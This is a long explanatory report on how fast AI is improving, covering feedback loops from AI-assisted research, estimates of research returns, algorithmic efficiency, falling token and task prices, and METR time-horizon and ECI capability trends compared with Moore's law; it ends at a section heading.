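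Money links these loops. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, which would pay for more chips. A company's revenue can fund its research in this way long before AI visibly affects the whole economy. All the loops would still slow eventually as software and chips approached their physical limits.

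### Estimates of the returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on β. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. This shows only that β is above zero. Sceptics who cite it against an explosion would need β to be larger than λ to rule out acceleration after full automation. In semiconductors, for example, ideas got harder to find, yet an earlier estimate by Davidson puts r at about 7 for computing hardware, which means that the cost of computing halved about seven times whenever cumulative research spending doubled.

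Most of the estimates for software come from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. They compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort in several fields, using the number of researchers to approximate effort. Eth and Davidson report these results and add rougher figures of their own.

| Field | Estimate of r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | Training efficiency against researchers |
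| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 | Efficiency in the use of data |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | Efficiency of the programs |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of the programs |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of the programs |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 28% yearly gains against 7% growth in programmers and computer science degrees |
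| GPUs, 2006–2022 | about 5 | Cost of computing against research spending |

Only the image-recognition result comes from a field close to today's leading AI systems, and its range includes values above and below 1. The estimates count researchers without adjusting for changes in their quality. Computing power also grew over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more experiments. The image-recognition figure measures how efficiently people can train a system, but the loop also depends on how efficiently they can run it.

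Eth and Davidson think that improvements made after training, such as better prompting, might raise these estimates of r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities, which efficiency data miss, might double them again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware. These adjustments are judgements, not measurements, and the final range is consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down.

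### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is while people still do much of the research. They calculate its strength by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from better algorithms. At a strength of 0.6, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research for a further 0.6% gain. Above 1, progress accelerates even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

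Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the effect of algorithms on capability in ECI points. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort. They put this threshold at 15% more research effort per point, or closer to 17% with compounding.

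Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey of Anthropic's staff, who said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold to reach the threshold. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that research requires more than labour.

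The result depends heavily on its inputs. The table repeats their calculation with one change at a time.

| Assumption | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, efficiency and research both tripling each year | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift | 0.28 |
| Uplift of 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Research effort growing fivefold a year | 0.38 |
| Efficiency growing tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Fourfold uplift, all of it in the last eight points | 1.1 |

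The lower uplifts are the two ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers. The tenfold growth is the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list for all algorithmic improvements together. Faster growth in research effort is also plausible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The last row matters because 9% is an average over more than a year. If most of the uplift came recently, the loop could already have passed the threshold. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the match between uplift and score is loose. In a research note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration a "very loose" first draft and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

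### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 in the terms used above. He calls the estimate tentative and bases it on diminishing returns at every step, from training and thinking time to the use of AI in research. He also points out that, without help, OpenAI's models could do only about 15 minutes' worth of human research work at an 80% success rate.

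Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments rise as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. With r at 1, a loop in which better software raised research output at this rate would have a strength of about 0.1. This is a rough check on Naam's range, not his own calculation. With the lower uplift figures, Cunningham and colleagues' method gives strengths of 0.14 and 0.28, which also fall short of the threshold, by factors of about 7 and 3.5.

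The check depends on several assumptions. Counting experiments treats them all as equally valuable, although AI might help researchers choose better ones. Experiments also need chips, so their number can stay low even when AI is useful. And people use a cheap tool freely, so the average value of 124 times as many tokens is a poor guide to what a more capable model would add. Naam's conclusion is strongest if the returns measured so far hold as models improve, and he accepts that new data could change it.

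In his follow-up post, Naam also questions λ. In Eth and Davidson's example, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Naam notes that Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. In the experiments with larger teams of AI agents that he finds most informative, each doubling of the team added at most a fixed amount to its ability to solve harder problems. If that holds for AI research, and each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more work than the last, the feedback loop slows down. However, more efficient software can also be used to run smarter or faster agents instead of more of them, and Naam agrees that additional agents help with speed.

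*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* presents the case of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects the measured returns to change abruptly. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem within about three years. In both fields, he argues, a computer can check the answers, so models can practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. This only partly answers Naam, because a shortage of experiments or good ideas could still limit what the extra work achieves. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom the essay places on Naam's side, estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

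### Three patterns on a chart

On a logarithmic chart of software efficiency, equal vertical steps are equal percentage gains, and the slope is the growth rate. The ECI already behaves like a logarithm, so it can be plotted on a linear scale.

**A steady line** appears in the model if people do all the research and their number grows at a constant rate. A loop of constant strength below 1 also gives a steady line. At a strength of 0.6, each gain from new researchers or chips brings a second gain 0.6 times as large as the first, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on. Together, these gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times the original gain. The line is steeper than it would be without the loop, but just as straight. A steady line is therefore evidence against a loop that has passed the threshold, but not against a weaker one.

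**A one-time change of slope** appears if the loop strengthens and then stays at its new strength. A rise in strength from 0.2 to 0.6 would eventually double the growth rate, because the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 2.5. The doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic in 2026 could come from such a change, but a single round of automation would also steepen the line for a year or two before the slope fell back. Faster chip purchases would steepen it too, even with no contribution from AI.

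A loop with a strength (r) above 1 would produce **a slope that keeps rising**, but this may be hard to recognise early. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, nearly two years pass before the doubling time falls to 4.5 months. That 1.5-month drop is much smaller than the uncertainty in an Epoch AI estimate of the doubling time of language models' training efficiency, which was about eight months with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The slope can also rise for years as companies automate one task after another, even if the loop never reaches the threshold and growth later settles at a higher rate. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing whether progress still sped up after allowing for new chips, new staff and newly automated tasks.

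The pattern may also differ between charts. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter for the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into research. If broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace, software efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness to most people kept rising at its old pace.

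## Compute and cost needed for a fixed result

Moore's law let people buy more computing for the same money. The closest equivalent in AI is a fall in the cost of the same result. To measure it, researchers choose a level of performance, such as 80% accuracy on a test, and compare the cost of the first system that reached it with the cost of later, cheaper systems that also reached it. If the cost falls by a factor of R in m months, it halves every m / log₂(R) months. Because cost has a true zero, it is meaningful to say that it has halved, whichever test the researchers choose.

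The resources needed for a fixed result can be measured in arithmetic operations or in money. Counting operations isolates improvements in methods, because a faster chip doesn't reduce the number of operations. The cost in money also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of each chip. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an example from image recognition. Less than a year after the announcement of a contest to train a network to a set accuracy, entrants had cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold fall. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold in four years.

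### Algorithms before deep learning

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware in logic problems, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), she found that the gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much playing strength a doubling of hardware adds, then credited software with the rest of the improvement. She considered her figures optimistic, partly because people notice fast-moving fields more and progress in them is easier to measure.

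This division between hardware and software isn't clean because, as Brundage pointed out, faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

The fastest long-term improvement that Hernandez and Brown found was in programs that choose the best plan, such as a delivery schedule, under a list of constraints. Commercial programs doubled their speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 such problems, with the hardware held fixed. The total speedup was nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. But the head of a company that sells one of these programs designed the test. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a different comparison, in which Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Algorithms for the same class of problem became only about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, doubling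 in speed every 40 months.

Progress also varies widely between problems. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found that about half of all algorithm families had barely improved. Those that did improve usually matched or beat Moore's law.

### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown found that EfficientNet, a neural network from 2019, needed 44 times less computation to train than AlexNet, from 2012, to identify objects in photographs with the same accuracy. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in the ImageNet test. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs until they matched this accuracy, then calculated the total computation by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images per pass and the number of passes through the training images. EfficientNet needed 22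 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

A 44-fold drop in compute is 5.46 halvings, or one every 15.4 months over the seven years. Hernandez and Brown round this to 16. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given about an 11-fold gain over the same period, a quarter of the gain from better algorithms. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, acknowledged in its summary of the study that computation per dollar had recently grown more slowly than a doubling every two years. At the 1.33-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found for GPUs, the gain over seven years would be only 7.4-fold.

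The 44-fold figure is less reliable than it looks. AlexNet's accuracy had almost levelled off after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to a network during training, which alone often raised a design's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. They found much faster progress in translation, where the compute needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years, but they had only a few data points outside image recognition.

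To avoid relying on one threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to published results for many vision models, with accuracy depending on compute, data and year of publication. They then calculated how much extra compute would have improved accuracy as much as another year of research did. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every 9 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 3.6 to 25.4 months, and the slow end is slightly slower than Moore's law.

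Erdil and Besiroglu offer two reasons why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress. Retraining old designs with modern software makes them look better than they were, and AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes progress look slow. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to label 88% correctly halves every 0.67 months. The second rate would cut the compute needed about 250,000-fold a year. An old design might need almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so any newer design that gets there with a reasonable amount looks vastly more efficient.

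For language models, Epoch AI's estimate of eight months comes from Rahman, Guo and colleagues (2024), who used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. Eight months corresponds to a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The published version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is much wider, although a 90% interval would normally be narrower than a 95% one. That is a yearly factor of between 1.5, barely above Moore's law, and 64. Rahman and colleagues also found that growth in compute had improved language models more than better algorithms had.

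### Why the newer estimates disagree

Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale underlies the ECI, estimated in 2025 that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. An analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, put the decline at 16- to 60-fold a year.

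| Estimate | What stays fixed | Halving time | Yearly factor | Range of yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, for comparison | Price of a chip, loosely | 24 months | 1.41 | |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 1.7 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy in image recognition | 9 months | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting text | 8 months | 2.8 | 1.5 to 64 |
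| Ho and colleagues | Capability score | 4.6 months | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Capability that another model has already reached | 2 to 3 months | 16 to 60 | |

Each row of the table measures something different, so the table is not evidence that progress accelerated, even though the estimates get faster down the table, roughly in order of publication. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant rate of improvement because their data were too poor to show whether the rate had changed.

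In *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, MIRI estimates how quickly developers learn to match existing models with less compute. Matching a model is easier than being first because developers know the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on a stronger model's answers. A commenter gave three reasons to think the estimate was too high: developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, test questions get into training data, and newer models are more likely to have been trained in step-by-step reasoning. The respondent accepted the first two but not the third, arguing that such training is as much an algorithmic improvement as a better network design, except that it may save training compute by using more each time someone runs the model.

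*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides what people call algorithmic progress into several kinds. One is optimisation for a particular chip or model size. This work never ends because the hardware keeps changing, but each optimisation has a ceiling. Another kind is better data, including answers written by experts or other models. Other changes, such as the ability to handle images, add new capabilities without improving efficiency. An estimate that counts better data as algorithmic progress will be higher than one that counts only better network designs.

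The compute saved by algorithmic progress also depends on model size. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes a year of algorithmic progress as a threefold cut in the compute needed for any given quality, with no change in how steeply compute must rise to improve quality further. Experiments suggest this is only partly right. Researchers who trained language models with and without individual innovations found that most innovations gave small savings that were the same at every scale. Together, these savings came to less than tenfold. They made up less than 10% of the total improvement that the researchers extrapolated for the largest training runs they considered, and the rest depends on scale.

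A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) with an old method and C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is training compute and both methods do equally well at C = 1. To match the new method's loss at compute C, the old method needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, so the new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of C^0.2. The saving is 1.6-fold at C = 10 and 16-fold at C = 1,000,000. A laboratory that trains only small models would gain little from the new method, but one whose compute budget grows each year would see its efficiency keep improving, even if nobody invented anything else.

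If much of the measured gain works like this, larger budgets produced part of the gain credited to algorithms in the table. That would add to Eth and Davidson's doubts about a feedback loop with fixed hardware.

Companies sometimes claim much larger gains. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an openly available model, with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of about $0.5 million. Even if the company's claim is accurate, it compares two developers and doesn't give a rate of progress, since nobody knows how efficient the best unpublished methods already were.

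### Training compute and the money behind it

The most dramatic comparisons with Moore's law usually involve training compute. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), which Hernandez and Brown cite, found that the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. That is about 18 doublings in at most six years, or one every four months or less. Moore's law would have brought an 8-fold increase. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Growth has since slowed to about fivefold a year and still comes mostly from higher spending rather than better efficiency.

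A developer's gains from efficiency and from spending multiply. Hernandez and Brown combined the 300,000-fold growth in compute up to 2018 with the 25-fold gain in efficiency at AlexNet's level over the same period. They estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold, where effective compute is the amount someone using 2012 methods would have needed for the same result. They call this estimate speculative because it assumes that the efficiency gain on AlexNet's task also applies to the largest models.

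The website AISafety.info gives later rates from Epoch AI, as of April 2025. Spending on the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, computation per dollar by 1.35 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these increased effective compute by a factor of 10.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for only about 13% of this growth, with the rest split roughly equally between spending and algorithms. If hardware had stopped improving, effective compute would still have grown nearly eightfold a year for as long as spending kept growing at the same rate.

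### OpenAI's perplexity data

Developers rarely publish how well their models do at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of these results in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed the measure as a basis for limits on AI development that all companies would share.

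A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so a lower value means better predictions. OpenAI measures this on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

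The improvement was very uneven. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the values for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are similar, although the models are almost three years apart. There was a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and another with an unreleased model. OpenAI describes a steep acceleration in 2026. It attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute and a smaller part to automation, but adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

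Pretraining at OpenAI therefore did accelerate visibly, though the company says this happened mostly without help from a feedback loop. Models also improved greatly during the long flat stretch before 2026. thezvi credits almost all of that progress to post-training and to models that reason before they answer. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so progress judged by this measure alone would have seemed to have nearly stopped.

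Part of the pattern may also be an artefact, because OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the values for later models would look too high. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it; thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on the same test with the same tokens, close to the value for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparison is harder for other companies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from researchers at Google DeepMind that a low value doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

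The data also can't show how much more efficient OpenAI's methods became, because Pachocki did not say how much compute each model used. Even effective compute is hard to infer from the data. Under Lu's formula for loss, again with κ = 0.063, the estimate depends on the floor E, which OpenAI says it does not know.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 times as much |
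| 0.5 | about 1,400 times as much |
| 0.6 | about 36,000 times as much |

### Prices of tokens and of finished tasks

The price of running a model at a given level of performance, usually charged by the token, has fallen even faster than the compute needed to train one. Lu cites the *AI Index*, an annual collection of AI statistics, for the size of the drop. The price of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, halving about every three months. Lu warns against comparing this directly with the 16-month doubling for AlexNet, because the AlexNet figure is based on a count of operations rather than a price.

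Other figures vary widely. Epoch AI compared token prices at several levels of performance and found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* reports OpenAI's claim that the price of a unit of intelligence falls 40-fold a year, which assumes that intelligence can be measured in units. Genbeta's *Hace un año, ChatGPT logró algo* describes a 390-fold fall in one year in the cost of scoring around 90% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the visual puzzles that Yarrow cited, from about $4,500 a task to $11.64. Genbeta remarks that Moore's law looks slow by comparison, but the $4,500 was the price of a record-breaking run that used an exceptional amount of computation, which left plenty of room for savings.

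Prices for a fixed result also fall in steps, whenever someone releases a cheaper model that can do the job. Suppose the cheapest suitable model costs $10 a task for a year, until a new release does it for $2. Someone who measures the year just before the release finds no fall in price, but moving the window forward by a day gives a fivefold fall.

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a more cautious estimate. It finds that the cost of running models falls 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed result, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms. That estimate adjusts for cheaper hardware and covers only open models, where competition leaves less room for profit margins. It is close to the threefold gain in training efficiency, though it concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

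A lower price per token does not always mean a cheaper task. The cost of a completed task is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

if a failed attempt costs nothing beyond its tokens. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) shows how these can move in different directions. OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4, but the new model used about 40% fewer tokens, so running the same set of tests cost about 20% more. Anthropic kept its price per token the same for Claude Opus 4.7, which used 35% to 40% more tokens than the version before it. If GPT-5.5 also succeeded 60% of the time where GPT-5.4 succeeded 50% of the time, the cost per completed task would not have changed at all. In practice, someone also has to notice each failure and deal with it, which may cost more than the tokens.

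The same article shows how the price of a fixed score can fall while the newest models become more expensive. GPT-5.5 at a medium setting matched the score of Opus 4.7 at its highest setting for about $1,200 instead of $4,800. But customers who always wanted OpenAI's latest model paid more than before.

### Which comparisons with Moore's law hold

The evidence that AI progress has outpaced Moore's law is strongest for prices. Even if prices fall only fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range, they halve every 5.2 months, more than four times as fast as Moore's law. For training efficiency, all the central estimates for AI are faster than Moore's law, but Erdil and Besiroglu's interval and Ho and colleagues' range both include slower rates, and the low end of Rahman and colleagues' interval is only just above Moore's law. All three come from researchers connected with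 Epoch AI, so they are not fully independent. Training compute has outgrown Moore's law by the widest margin and for the longest period, but mainly because companies spent more.

As with Nordhaus's light, a fall in cost does not bring an equal rise in usefulness. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month on a model as capable as GPT-3.5 and another $5,000 on people who check its work. If the model becomes 280 times cheaper, the firm saves $996 a month, but its total bill falls by only 17%. The lower price might also make new uses worthwhile, but how many depends on what customers want, not on the size of the price cut.

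Measuring the cost of a fixed result also leaves out new capabilities, which Hernandez and Brown think probably account for more of the progress in AI than the efficiency gains they measured. In their example, scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players, could easily have taken more than a thousand times as much compute. A series that starts with AlphaGo doesn't include any of that gain.

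## Capability scores and task length over time

METR's time horizons and the ECI, two public data series, track the best models available at each date, so they capture new capabilities that the cost of a fixed result leaves out. They can't show how many times more useful AI has become, but they can show whether and when progress has sped up.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its January 2026 version has 228 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour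 and four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance p of completing a task of length t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%. The horizon for an 80% success rate is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how reliably they do shorter tasks.

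The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who knows the project well might need much less time.

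### Doubling times since 2019

The original paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. One of its main authors later wrote for METR that the horizon rose about sixfold over the next nine months, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. The table shows the estimates METR published in January 2026 and those from its older, smaller set of tasks.

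| Models included | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly factor | Doubling time, old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 165 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 109 days |

All of these are much faster than Moore's law, and the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, as it would if progress were accelerating. But the doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's, which cut the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days. METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day figure. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a slower estimate for 2024, possibly one doubling every four months, or a factor of 8 a year.

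The results for individual models show when the growth happened. All the intervals below come from METR except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
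| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon barely moved in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It then rose twelvefold in nine months, doubling every 2.5 months, and about fivefold in the next nine, doubling every 3.7 months. The first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, came out during the fastest stretch. A trend line that starts in 2024 includes all of that stretch, so it is steeper than the later growth.

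Part of the burst may come from the tasks themselves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly steadily with the logarithm of length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the two-to-30-minute range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a modest gain in ability greatly lengthened their horizons. This can't explain the whole acceleration, because horizons kept growing quickly after they passed 30 minutes.

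Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for several such errors and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to its most skilled people, because it would then underestimate the length of those tasks in particular. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

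### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

Until March 2026, METR's curve-fitting method mistakenly penalised steep curves. This made all the curves slightly too shallow and overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. According to METR, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. This hardly changes the trend. Even if Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the average doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would rise only from 4.9 to 5.2 months.

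A shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, METR has human completion times for only five of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, its 50% point lies near the end of the data or beyond it, so its horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on a few results. The next table shows how Opus 4.6's horizon shifts when METR changes one part of the analysis.

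| Change | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None, after the March correction | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7.2 hours |
| Allow for errors in the task lengths | about 8 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |

Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve has to be shallow to fit these failures, which stretches it towards longer tasks. Without the failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls even though the model is credited with more successes, while the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

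The fall to 7.2 hours comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in AI research. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of them, while Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this kind of optimisation. As for the last row, some of the tasks that appear longest probably had their lengths overestimated.

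In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. One more doubling from 16 hours would take the horizon past the longest task in the set, so METR can't use these tasks to tell whether growth sped up later in 2026, when a feedback loop would have been more likely to have an effect.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which date from 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, which is rapid growth but not acceleration if the doubling time stays constant.

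### The path of the ECI

The ECI is less likely to run out of difficult questions because it combines many benchmarks. Models tested on two benchmarks link them on a common scale. Suppose that scores on both rise with a slope of 0.2 per point of capability, and that one model scores 50% on the easier benchmark while a stronger model scores 88%. By the ECI formula, the models are 10 points apart, since σ(0.2 × 10) is 0.88. If the stronger model scores 50% on the harder benchmark, that benchmark must be 10 points more difficult than the easier one. A newer model that answers nearly everything on the easier benchmark can then be placed on the scale using its score on the harder one. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks at once.

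According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 is almost the same, so the pace nearly doubled once and then stayed roughly steady. The score rose at about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 and about 16 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but each of these rates depends on only two models.

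The two series agree fairly well. Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 7.5 months at the pace before April 2024, about 8 points a year, and every 4.3 months at 14 points a year. These are close to METR's estimates of seven months since 2019 and possibly four in 2024. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the rule comes from comparing the same models on both measures, and both depend heavily on programming and mathematics.

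### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

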